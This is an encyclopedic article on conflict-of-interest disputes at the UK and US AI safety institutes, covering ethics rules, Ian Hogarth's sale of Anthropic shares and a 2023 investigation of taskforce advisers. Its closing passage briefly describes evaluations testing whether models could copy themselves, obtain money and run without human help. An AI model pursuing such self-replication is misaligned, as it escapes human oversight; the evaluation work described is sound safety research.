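# Conflict-of-interest disputes over the leaders and staff of national AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2025

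## What the institutes do and which conflict rules apply to their staff

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence models and study the risks those models pose. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced one in the autumn of 2023 and drew leaders and staff from the small group of people who build, finance and study these models. Disputes followed over conflicts of interest, which are private interests that could improperly influence how someone carries out a public duty. The disputes concerned shareholdings, former employers, funders and later jobs.

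### Founding, names and powers

Rishi Sunak's government announced the UK body in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. (A foundation model is a general-purpose system, like the one behind ChatGPT, trained on very large amounts of data.) In May, Sunak held a Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the "frontier developers" that build the most advanced models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the body to that meeting. The meeting can't be the whole origin, since it came a month after the announcement, but the companies were involved early. The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*, and the AI Safety Institute on 2 November.

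The UK AI Safety Institute was set up within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the functions of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. The same paper says that the institute "is not a regulator", will not designate any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026 the UK government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as set out in *Machinery of Government changes*.

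The Biden administration set up the US institute after the president's October 2023 executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that writes technical standards and has no power to license AI models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. The center got another new name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost exactly the tasks that CAISI had.

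Neither institute could compel a company to hand over an unreleased model. In the UK, access began with a promise by AI companies to give the government's taskforce "early or priority access", which the government reported in a June 2023 press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The US institute signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, covering access before and after public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. In 2026 CAISI made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the commerce secretary's directives. An executive order of June 2026 kept the system voluntary.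 Under the order, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days with certain models before the first outside partners get them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

British ministers have had several chances to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether they would, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, and made no commitment. By October 2026, the weakness of operating without those powers was plain. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounted reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute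 was testing the latest generation, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Nobody at either institute can approve a model or fine its maker, so a conflicted official could not trade a licence for a favour. But staff learn about unreleased products early, help decide which risks to test for and which results to publish, influence research funding, and advise ministers. Developers also give the institutes access voluntarily, so an institute that angers a developer may lose access to its next model, a pressure that rules on personal interests do not address.

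### Why the institutes hired from the industry

Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT, presented the UK institute's overlap with AI labs as a strength in a written answer to Parliament on 1 July 2025, titled *Artificial Intelligence*. She said the institute drew its technical talent "from the best AI labs in the world, including: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind." She was answering a question about whether Britain should host an international AI safety agency.

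The need for skills is a strong argument for hiring people with ties to AI developers. DSIT observed in 2023 that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most evaluations took place inside the top companies, where no outsider could verify them. People with experience of this work had probably gained it at a developer or at one of a few research groups close to the developers. The AI Security Institute lists among its leaders a chief technology officer who led OpenAI's governance team, and a chief scientist and a research director who between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. DSIT also planned for companies to lend staff on secondment, and secondees normally remain employees of their company during the secondment.

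Government salaries are far below what frontier developers offer, and the US institute's entire allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people will accept lower pay because they believe in the work. Others can afford to because they hold valuable shares from an earlier job, so low pay may tend to select for people whose financial interests later cause conflicts.

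Speed also mattered, because Sunak wanted research results before the AI safety summit in November 2023. In a June 2023 press release, the government promised the new body the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, the pandemic unit that the venture capitalist Kate Bingham had chaired. It chose as chair Ian Hogarth, an investor who had contacts across the sector and could start quickly. A slower recruitment would have left more time to examine his interests.

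### Five kinds of interest

Shareholdings are the easiest conflicts of interest to see. An evaluator who owns stock in a developer has a financial stake in its test results, because a bad result could affect the stock's value. When he became chair, Hogarth agreed to give up personal holdings in companies building foundation models.

Past employment can leave a person with loyalties, friendships and sometimes equity. Jade Leung left OpenAI in 2023 to become the UK institute's chief technology officer, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. An interest of this kind comes from her career and doesn't imply that she did anything wrong. Research funding creates conflicts more through dependence. A professor whose laboratory relies on one donor's grants, and who advises an institute on which research groups to support, has a reason to avoid displeasing that donor.

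A commitment to a school of thought is harder to identify. The usual example is effective altruism, a movement that aims to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its donors fund much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. An official already convinced that advanced AI could kill everyone may test for loss of control first and for biased outputs later, if at all.

Finally, the prospect of a later job at a company gives an official a reason to please it now. Disputes of this kind often surface only once the job is public. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a role with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She called this "a clear conflict of interest"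 and asked the government whether some conflicts were too significant for recusal, which means staying out of the decisions concerned.

Any of these interests can produce an actual, potential or perceived conflict. An official who owns shares in an AI company has an actual conflict if she is deciding whether to publish a damaging evaluation of its model. The conflict is potential if she works on something unrelated but could move to evaluations. It is perceived if she has sold the shares but the public still believes she owns them, or reasonably doubts that she sold them all. The June 2023 press release made Hogarth and DSIT jointly responsible for all three types, which is a demanding standard because an official can fail it without doing anything wrong.

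### Whether a belief can be a conflict

People who say a researcher's views can create a conflict of interest usually worry less about one person's opinions than about concentration. If a single movement supplies much of an institute's staff, advisers and contractors, the movement's priorities may become public policy without a vote. DSIT's 2023 plan for the UK institute put societal impacts, including bias and discrimination, among its four evaluation priorities. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told Onwurah's committee that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on risks with security implications. A minister made that choice openly and answered for it in Parliament, but the worry is that officials will make such choices quietly when they design a test or award a grant.

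The opposing view is that anyone who has studied AI risk for a decade has reached some conclusion about it, which may be that the danger is overblown, so a rule against strong views would leave the work to people who had never thought about it. Divestment and recusal, the usual remedies for a conflict of interest, don't fit either. An official can't sell a belief, and one who stepped aside from every matter it affected would have no work left to do.

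US ethics rules mostly support this second view. A note in the federal impartiality regulation states that nothing in it suggests an employee should stay out of a matter because of political, religious or moral views. But the regulation does count active participation in an organisation as a relationship that can require recusal when the organisation is a party to the matter. That seems the right place to draw the line, because an official can declare a salary, a grant or a board seat, and an outsider can check it. Many complaints about ideology also turn out to be partly about money or jobs. Concentration of opinion is still a problem, but it is one for whoever decides the mix of people to hire.

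### The UK rules

British rules on outside appointees come mainly from codes and terms of appointment. Appointees who breach them can lose their posts, but a breach is not in itself a crime.

Ministers fill many public posts through competitions that the Commissioner for Public Appointments oversees, with an independent panel member who can question candidates about their interests. Direct ministerial appointments, typically to short or advisory roles, have neither the Commissioner's oversight nor the independent panel member. The minister can choose someone without a competition, and the department that wants to make the appointment is responsible for examining the person's interests.

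The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies* is the main text on conduct. It requires members to publicly declare any financial or non-financial interests, their own or those of close family, that may conflict with their duties or appear to. Members must withdraw from the discussion and decision of any matter in which they have a financial interest. They must also withdraw if a non-financial interest might suggest a danger of bias, a test that leaves more room for argument. The Code contains no general duty to sell shares, so any divestment depends on what the department and the appointee agree. The Code was written for bodies with their own boards and is not well suited to a taskforce inside a department, so the terms of appointment have to specify how it applies to the taskforce's chair.

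Much then depends on the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. As accounting officer, the permanent secretary answers personally to Parliament for the propriety of the department's spending, and can demand a written direction from a minister who insists on improper spending. This gives an official outside party politics a strong reason to check that the safeguards are adequate, but it does not by itself make those safeguards public.

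The institute's ordinary staff are civil servants, covered by a separate text, the *Civil Service Management Code*. They must tell the department about business interests and shareholdings they could further through their official position, and follow its instructions on keeping or selling them.

For up to two years after they leave, depending on seniority, former civil servants may need approval under the business appointment rules before taking an outside job. The government can impose a cooling-off period before they start, or forbid them to lobby it or use privileged information. Departments decide most cases, and an independent body advises on the most senior ones. These rules don't cover a chair or adviser who was never a civil servant, unless the terms of appointment include them.

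### The US rules

Federal law is harsher and more exact. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute, executive-branch employees may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that will affect their own financial interests. Giving advice or making a recommendation counts as taking part. The statute also treats as the employee's own the interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside organisation the employee serves as an officer or employee, and any company with which the employee is negotiating for a job. A "particular matter" is one focused on specific parties or on an identifiable group, and an evaluation of one company's unreleased model would almost certainly qualify. Prosecutors need not show that the official was biased or gained anything. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation.

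An employee with such an interest can stay out of the matter, sell the asset or seek a waiver. The appointing official may grant an ordinary employee a written waiver in advance, after full disclosure, if the official finds that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. Regulations also exempt small holdings, including up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares of companies that are parties to a matter. That exemption does not cover shares in private companies, which commonly make up the wealth of AI start-up employees.

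The impartiality regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers former employers and carries no criminal penalty. For one year after leaving an employer, an official should not work on a matter in which that employer is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality. The official judges this first, but the agency can overrule that judgement. The agency can also authorise the official to take part if the government's need for that person outweighs the concern about impartiality. This is easy to justify at an institute with few qualified evaluators. After the year ends, the regulation no longer covers the former employer automatically, but lasting ties can still give reason to question the official's impartiality.

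Financial disclosure rules depend on an employee's rank. Senior officials file a report listing their assets in broad bands of value, and anyone may request it. Many lower-ranking employees whose work affects outside parties file a confidential form that only ethics officials see. A journalist can therefore look up the assets of the institute's director, but usually not those of the researcher running the tests.

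18 U.S.C. 207 restricts former employees' contact with the government, but not their choice of employer. They may never represent someone else before the government on a matter involving specific parties if they worked on it personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their official responsibility during their last year in government. Senior officials must also wait a year before contacting their old agency on anyone else's behalf to seek official action. Under this statute alone, an evaluator who tested a company's model could immediately join that company and advise it behind the scenes, as long as someone else contacted NIST.

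## Ian Hogarth: a chair with shares in AI companies

Ian Hogarth, the institute's first chair, was the first serious test of the British rules. The government announced on 18 June 2023 that he would lead the institute, then a taskforce, and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He owned shares in Anthropic, whose models the taskforce expected to examine, and in several smaller AI companies.

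### From start-up investor to chair

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, took a master's degree specialising in machine learning and co-founded Songkick, a concert-discovery service, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* From 2018 he co-wrote the annual *State of AI* report. In 2021 he set up the venture capital firm Plural with Taavet Hinrikus, a co-founder of the money-transfer company Wise. City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK* links his appointment to an op-ed on the dangers of AI that he wrote after a dinner party with AI experts.

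By then Hogarth had been investing his own money in start-ups for years. The Network Search's *Ian Hogarth*, a weak source that reproduces his career profile, gives a total of more than 100 companies between 2013 and 2021. It names twenty, including Anthropic, the British AI company Faculty and the defence company Helsing. It also describes the chair's job as part-time and unpaid, so the government had little to offer in return for a large financial sacrifice. It probably couldn't have recruited him if it had insisted that he leave Plural and sell all his investments.

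In its announcement the UK government praised his "strong commercial experience and connections across the AI sector", which were largely what made his interests a problem. It mentioned the conflict only in the notes to editors at the end. There it gave the promised sale of his foundation-model holdings as an example of what he had agreed to do, and extended it to makers of "foundation model safety tools". It also promised regular checks as the taskforce's work developed. It did not name the companies, set a deadline for the sales or explain at what price he would sell, so readers knew from the first day that the new chair had potential conflicts but could not tell how big they were.

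### The agreement with the permanent secretary

DSIT's register *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists the companies and sets out the terms he agreed with the department's permanent secretary. Those terms took effect on his appointment, which the register dates to 12 June 2023 in one place and 14 June in another.

Under the main term, Hogarth could not hold investments "related directly" to the taskforce's work. The department judged four holdings to be in scope: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion; Conjecture, a London start-up that researches AI safety; and Lakera, which sells software that protects AI applications from attacks such as malicious prompts. Including the safety companies was sensible, because a government finding that models are too easy to attack would help companies sell defences, and the taskforce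 might have wanted to hire such a company itself.

Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which did a good deal of work for government, even though the department had judged that stake out of scope. The register contains no explanation for the Faculty sale. Presumably Hogarth or the department thought the holding would look bad whatever its formal status. If so, the scope test covered fewer holdings than they thought the public would object to.

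Hogarth kept his shares in Stability AI, but "made arrangements such that he will receive no personal financial gain" from them. He may have been unable to find a buyer. Stability AI raised $101 million in 2022 and then failed to raise a larger round as its costs rose, according to Bloomberg's *Stability AI is no longer controlled by former CEO Emad Mostaque* (2024). In June 2024 it named a new chief executive and raised about $80 million.

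The published promise of no gain leaves unclear whether Hogarth could still recover his original investment, since a gain is normally what an investor gets back above what he paid. If he could, he had a reason to want Stability AI to survive, which was uncertain in early 2024. He had no such reason if he had signed away all the proceeds, for example to a charity.

Another term barred Hogarth from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. This covered the most obvious way for an official to enrich a company, but procurement was probably a small part of the taskforce's dealings with Anthropic. A chair can also influence which models his staff test, how they describe the results and how hard they press for access. The published terms did not keep Hogarth out of those decisions while he waited to sell his Anthropic shares. An American official with the same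 shares would have needed a waiver to work on any evaluation of an Anthropic model.

It is also unclear which companies the recusal covered once the sales were complete. According to the register, holdings outside the scope were "not subject to any mitigation measures", and recusal is a mitigation measure. On a strict reading, then, the recusal covered only Stability AI. The department may have meant it to cover every holding. That would make more sense, because a company unrelated to the institute's research can still bid for its contracts.

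Hogarth also promised not to share non-public information from his role with his outside interests. Such information could be worth a lot to an investor, because someone who knows months ahead what the next models can do also has a good idea which start-ups those models will make obsolete. But Hogarth was a general partner at Plural and one of the firm's decision-makers, so he could tell his partners nothing and still judge a founder's pitch differently because of a test result he had seen. No outsider could detect that, and he might not always have noticed it himself.

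The terms allowed him to carry on his normal business at Plural, but he would take no part in decisions to buy or sell its investments in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed to recuse himself from "any direct economic interest in such companies", except as a minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle (a fund that pools many people's money).

If Hogarth had invested in another firm's venture fund and its managers then bought Anthropic shares, he would own a small stake in Anthropic that he hadn't chosen and couldn't sell separately. Forcing him to leave the whole fund would be harsh, and under the exception he wouldn't have to. But the exception is looser for venture capital than it would be for a pension fund with thousands of holdings, because a venture fund makes a few dozen investments and a single success can produce most of its profit.

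It is less clear how the exception applied to Plural itself. Partners in a venture firm usually receive a share of the profits, and a partner who helps to run the firm is hardly passive. But a partner who has withdrawn from all decisions about a particular company could argue that he is passive with respect to that company and can keep his share of the profit from it. The register doesn't resolve this or identify any Plural investment that the department judged to be in scope.

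### Selling at the June 2023 price

Under the most unusual term, Hogarth would sell his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever they were worth on the day of the sale. DSIT said the aim was for him to receive "no economic benefit for events subsequent to his appointment". Shares in private companies can take months to sell, and without such a rule the chair would profit from good news about the company during that time.

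Suppose a chair owns £100,000 of shares in a private AI company on his first day. If the shares triple in value before he sells them, he still receives only £100,000. A buyer who pays that price gets shares worth £300,000, in effect a gift of £200,000. If the shares instead halve to £50,000, the chair still receives £100,000 under the rule as DSIT describes it, and the buyer overpays by £50,000.

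| Terms of sale | Shares triple to £300,000 | Shares halve to £50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Market price on the day | Chair gets £300,000 | Chair gets £50,000 |
| Fixed June price | Chair gets £100,000, buyer gains £200,000 | Chair gets £100,000, buyer loses £50,000 |
| June price as a ceiling | Chair gets £100,000, buyer gains £200,000 | Chair gets £50,000 |

Few buyers would agree to overpay for shares that had already fallen. A fixed price therefore holds whether the shares rise or fall only if the buyer commits to it at the start, before anyone knows how their value will change, and completes the purchase later. Without such a buyer, Hogarth would have had to accept the market price for any shares that had lost value, and the June figure would only have capped what he could receive.

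A ceiling ensures that the chair never profits from events after his appointment. But he still loses money if the company does badly before the sale, so he has a reason to avoid harming it. A fixed price removes that reason, because nothing that happens to the company changes what he receives. It also protects him from a loss, which is itself an economic benefit from later events and so fits poorly with DSIT's stated aim. The fixed price still seems the better protection for an official who oversees tests of the company's products, because making him indifferent to how the company fares is worth slightly overpaying him if the shares fall.

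The buyer's identity also matters, because a chair who sells shares far below market value to a friend, or to a fund in which he has a stake, may benefit in another way. The register contains no buyers' names and no explanation of how the June 2023 price was worked out. Private companies have no daily share price, and the usual guide, the price in the latest funding round, can be many months old.

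Anthropic's history suggests a tripling was a modest assumption. The crypto exchange FTX bought 13.5 per cent of the company for $500 million in late 2021, which implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion. The executives winding up FTX sold the shares for $1.34 billion in 2024, according to Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*. By January 2025 Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $60 billion (Barr, *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*, 2025). In November 2026 it floated on the Nasdaq at $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

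Those valuations overstate what an early shareholder gained, because a company issues new shares each time it raises money, which reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own. FTX's 13.5 per cent stake would have shrunk to about 2.5 per cent by the flotation. The venture firm Sound Ventures, which invested $435 million in 2023, is a better guide for someone who held shares that year. Its stake was worth about $7 billion at the flotation, according to NTV's *İngiltere hükümetindeki görevi için hissesini satmıştı. Milyonlarca doları kaçırdı* (2026). That is roughly sixteen times what the firm paid, and at that rate the hypothetical £100,000 would have become £1.6 million.

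In a podcast interview with the broadcaster Amol Rajan, Hogarth called the sale of his shares a very expensive decision and mentioned that he had a mortgage. He thought it wrong for someone who helps shape the rules on AI to own shares in a company those rules affect. The Times estimated that the sale cost him at least $10 million, according to HuffPost Greece's *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια*. If his shares had done as well as those of Sound Ventures, his stake would have been worth around $670,000 in 2023. This is a rough calculation from a press estimate, but it's the only public indication of the stake's size.

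The price rule probably accounts for very little of the $10 million. It took away only what the shares gained between June 2023 and the day he sold them. He would have missed the later gains even if he had divested at market price. How much the rule cost him depends on the date of the sale, which DSIT did not publish.

### What outsiders could check

DSIT first published the register on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after Hogarth started. In that time the government had held its AI safety summit and turned the taskforce into an institute, and nobody outside government could confirm that the chair no longer owned part of Anthropic. The department seems to have been slow with everybody, rather than doing Hogarth a favour. It released *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024), which covers another outside adviser, on 10 October, and opened a general collection of its registers four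 days later.

Keeping quiet about a sale can be justified while it is under way, because buyers will offer less to someone they know has to sell. That reason is weaker if the parties have fixed the price in advance, and it no longer applies once the sale is complete. NTV, drawing on a Daily Mail article, places the Anthropic sale in 2023. The official register is less precise, but it suggests that the sales had taken place by October 2024. The first version, published that month, probably already recorded them, because the only change DSIT logged when it updated the register in February 2025 was Hogarth's reappointment.

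A bigger gap is that the register does not identify the holdings that the department judged out of scope. It mentions only "a number of financial interests in companies" that Hogarth had declared to the permanent secretary. It also mentions his wife's investments without identifying them, although it does name the carbon-removal start-up she runs. DSIT gave more detail about others. In the UK government's *Register of interests for the Departmental Board in 2024/25*, the entry for Jason Chin, a scientist and non-executive director, names the private company in which he held shares.

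The department decided for itself what counted as "scope", and nobody else could check its decisions without the names of the start-ups in which Hogarth held shares. No independent panel member had looked at his interests either, because he was a direct ministerial appointee. Listing a hundred start-ups would have been tedious, though, and some of them might have preferred to keep their shareholders private.

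DSIT needed a narrow test because many of the companies in Hogarth's career profile use AI somewhere, and a rule against owning any of them would exclude almost every technology investor. A narrow test still produces close calls. Hogarth is a director of Unitary and led Plural's investment in it, according to Slush's *Ian Hogarth*, which describes Unitary's product as AI that detects harmful content online. The department put Lakera, which guards AI applications against misuse, on its list and left Unitary off. That decision is defensible, because Unitary checks what people post on platforms and doesn't protect foundation models. Outsiders could have disputed it, but only because Unitary happens to appear among his directorships.

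The register does not mention Helsing, which builds AI for European armed forces. Hogarth may have sold his shares in the company before June 2023. If he had not, the department must have counted them among the unnamed holdings outside the scope, which he had no obligation to sell. Leaving Helsing out would have been reasonable in 2023, when the taskforce was studying general-purpose models and had no role in buying weapons. The question became harder in February 2025, when the institute took its new name and its focus on security. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists research areas from cyber misuse to human control of AI systems but does not include military equipment, so a narrow reading of the scope would still have excluded a defence company.

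The government promised in 2023 to keep such questions under review as the work changed. DSIT updated the register two weeks after the new name took effect. The update lists the same four companies as in scope and gives no sign that anyone reconsidered the rest, though this may have happened in private.

### Criticism and the end of his term

Hogarth has drawn less criticism than Matt Clifford, the adviser whose register DSIT released the same month. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* complained that the department had left interests out of Clifford's published entry. DSIT replied that he had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full". The department could defend Hogarth the same way, but a full declaration to officials doesn't help members of the public who never see it. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology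 Committee asked of Clifford whether recusal is always enough, and the same question applies to Hogarth as a chair who remains a partner in a venture firm.

While Hogarth was chair, Plural moved its headquarters from London to Estonia, and City AM linked the move to fears that technology investors were leaving Britain. He and Hinrikus had each controlled 20 per cent of Plural UK Management, which a new Estonian company now owns outright. Plural attributed the change to operational efficiency and said its British operations would continue. The move has no bearing on whether Hogarth judged AI models fairly, but it left the register out of date, because the register lists the British company and no Estonian one.

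By November 2026, when Anthropic was on the stock market, newspapers were telling Hogarth's story as one of sacrifice. He said that "grotesque" examples of graft during the pandemic had influenced him, according to Head Topics' *Ian Hogarth Loses $10 Million After Quitting Anthropic for Rishi Sunak Role*. (The headline is misleading because he was an investor in Anthropic, not an employee.) The coverage also focused on Rishi Sunak, who had asked Hogarth to take the job and later became an adviser to Anthropic. In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs said it did not think anyone could reasonably see that post as a reward for what Sunak had done in office.

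Hogarth's last recorded term as chair ended on 9 December 2025, and nobody appears to have succeeded him. The institute's website still listed him as chair in mid-2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published that September, does not mention a new chair, and the November articles about his Anthropic shares still described him as chair. The separate post of director did change hands. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a longtime government adviser, took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

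If Hogarth has stayed on, it is unclear what terms bind him. He made his agreement with the permanent secretary of DSIT, a department that no longer exists, and the register covers no appointment after December 2025. The register also contains no limit on what he may buy or where he may work after he leaves, so under the published terms he could invest in Anthropic the day after stepping down.

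## The UK institute's advisers, researchers and partner organisations

Hogarth's agreement with the permanent secretary applied only to him. By September 2023 his taskforce also had a seven-member advisory board, two university researchers helping to plan its work, and six partner organisations. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave the public one sentence on conflicts of interest, at the end of its first progress report. Appointments would "comply with the normal DSIT conflicts of interest policy", and appointees would be subject to "the standard business appointment rules" when they left.

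### The October 2023 investigation

Shortly before the AI safety summit, the campaigning non-profit The Citizens published a report that called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest to Big Tech and government". Byline Times then published a press version, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, on 30 October.

The investigation named four people. Three sat on the advisory board: Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and pioneer of modern AI; Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI until 2021; and Matt Clifford, whose investment firm had raised money from DeepMind's co-founders. The fourth, David Krueger, was a Cambridge academic who was helping the taskforce decide what to research. The Citizens' report made the board seem more uniform than it was by leaving out the other four members: the director of GCHQ, two national security officials and a practising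 GP.

The Citizens used mostly public sources to document jobs, grants and investments. It phrased many of its inferences as questions, such as whether Bengio's link to a company that sells software to the British government had "any role to play" in his selection. It didn't identify any decision that one of the four had skewed to favour a funder or former employer. Outsiders could hardly have found one, because the taskforce was four months old and had published little. The findings are therefore better evidence of potential and perceived conflicts than of actual ones.

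Byline Times asked DSIT what its conflict policy meant in practice, and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. DSIT did not respond, though the second question needed only a yes or no. Its silence left readers to suspect Christiano of a conflict of interest he may not have had.

### Yoshua Bengio, Google and ServiceNow

Google gave Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, $4.5 million over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020 and another $1.5 million in 2022, according to The Citizens. The total is $10 million, though it is unclear whether in Canadian or US dollars. The money went to Mila, not to Bengio, but some of it was recent when he joined the board, and the taskforce planned to test models from Google DeepMind.

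How much this mattered depends on how badly Mila needed the money. Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker associated with effective altruism, looked into that before making its own grant. Its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes Mila as "already fairly well-funded" and able to make only limited use of more. An institute in that position can risk displeasing a donor, so the assessment weakens the suggestion that Bengio depended on Google, although it was six years old by 2023.

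The other claim concerned Element AI, a company that Bengio co-founded in 2016 to find business uses for AI research. It was running out of money when ServiceNow, a Californian software company, bought it in 2020 for $230 million. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees including Bengio, who stayed on as a research adviser. The Citizens did not say what his share was.

It then listed ServiceNow's work for the NHS and two British ministries, and a £9 million investment by the Crown Prosecution Service. The £9 million went to DXC, a partner company that runs ServiceNow's systems. None of this business was visibly connected to the taskforce, whose advisers did not choose software for hospitals or prosecutors. Bengio should have declared a current advisory role, but it is hard to see how he could have used his seat on the board to help ServiceNow.

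The Citizens listed a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy to Mila under Krueger's name, because Krueger had helped to arrange it, but missed Bengio's closer tie to the funder. Open Philanthropy earmarked $1.6 million of the grant for Bengio and his co-investigators, and the rest for two professors at McGill University. Bengio had told Open Philanthropy that he could use an extra $400,000 a year for AI safety research, and it gave him the full amount for four years.

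That grant had run out by the time Bengio became an adviser. Open Philanthropy later gave Mila another $2 million over two years, apparently in 2024. By then Bengio had a more influential role, as the British government had commissioned him to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, an international review of the evidence on AI risks. In 2025 he also founded LawZero, an AI safety non-profit whose early donors included Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). His link to effective altruist money therefore grew stronger after The Citizens published its investigation.

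### David Krueger's research grants

Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received approximately $2.3M from EA bodies". The five grants listed by The Citizens add up to $2.34 million, but the funders' pages support only part of that total and don't show that Krueger received the money personally.

| Funder | Amount given by The Citizens | What the funder's pages show |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | Unconfirmed |
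| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $880,000 | $1,000,000 recommended for his research group |
| Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | $250,000 over four years, through Cambridge |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 | $200,000, with up to $120,000 to be repaid |
| EA Foundation Fund | $10,000 | Unconfirmed |
| Open Philanthropy | Not listed | $140,050 to a charity working with him |

The second row is probably correct, though it looks like a mistake. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) explains that the fund expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to support Krueger as well, and wanted to share the cost. The two agreed that the first $120,000 of any Survival and Flourishing money would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) then listed $1 million for Krueger's group from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of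 Skype. Subtracting the repayment leaves $880,000.

The other discrepancies are harder to explain. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for Krueger's research, and another Open Philanthropy grant funded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's collaboration with him, but neither matches the $1 million at the top of The Citizens' list. The smallest item is also doubtful, because Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, a list of 46 grants that includes those the Effective Altruism Foundation paid out on the fund's behalf, has no entry for Krueger. The funders' pages therefore confirm about $1.33 million of the $2.34 million.

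They also show that the money was for a laboratory. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for doctoral students and computing, and the larger grants went through Cambridge in America, a charity that raises money for the university. A professor has a real interest in a well-funded group because it brings him students, publications and standing, but he can't keep the money himself. The Citizens' list gives no figure for the most likely source of personal income, his freelance work as a mentor for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism.

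At least one of these interests was current in 2023, because Open Philanthropy dates its four-year grant to April 2021. Krueger was also well placed to help his funders' cause. Grantmakers make no profit from a government research programme, but one that concentrates on the risks they care about adds public money to theirs and may bring work to their other grantees.

The donors behind these funders had a commercial stake in AI, which The Citizens did not mention. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, took part in it. Krueger's connection to Anthropic through them was remote, but a declaration form covering only his own shares would not have recorded it.

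Krueger later became a research director at the UK institute. According to his CIFAR profile, *David Krueger*, he took up a research chair in 2025 at Mila, where he had once studied under Bengio. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds the chair.

### ARC Evals and the other partners

Christiano's most direct conflict of interest involved the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit he co-founded, more than OpenAI. ARC Evals, a team inside ARC that tested models for dangerous abilities, was one of the Frontier AI Taskforce's first partners. In its best-known tests, the team checked whether a model could copy itself to new computers, obtain money and keep running without human help. The taskforce planned to work closely with ARC Evals on risks "just beyond the frontier" in the lead-up to the summit. The team separated from ARC later in 2023 and took the name METR.

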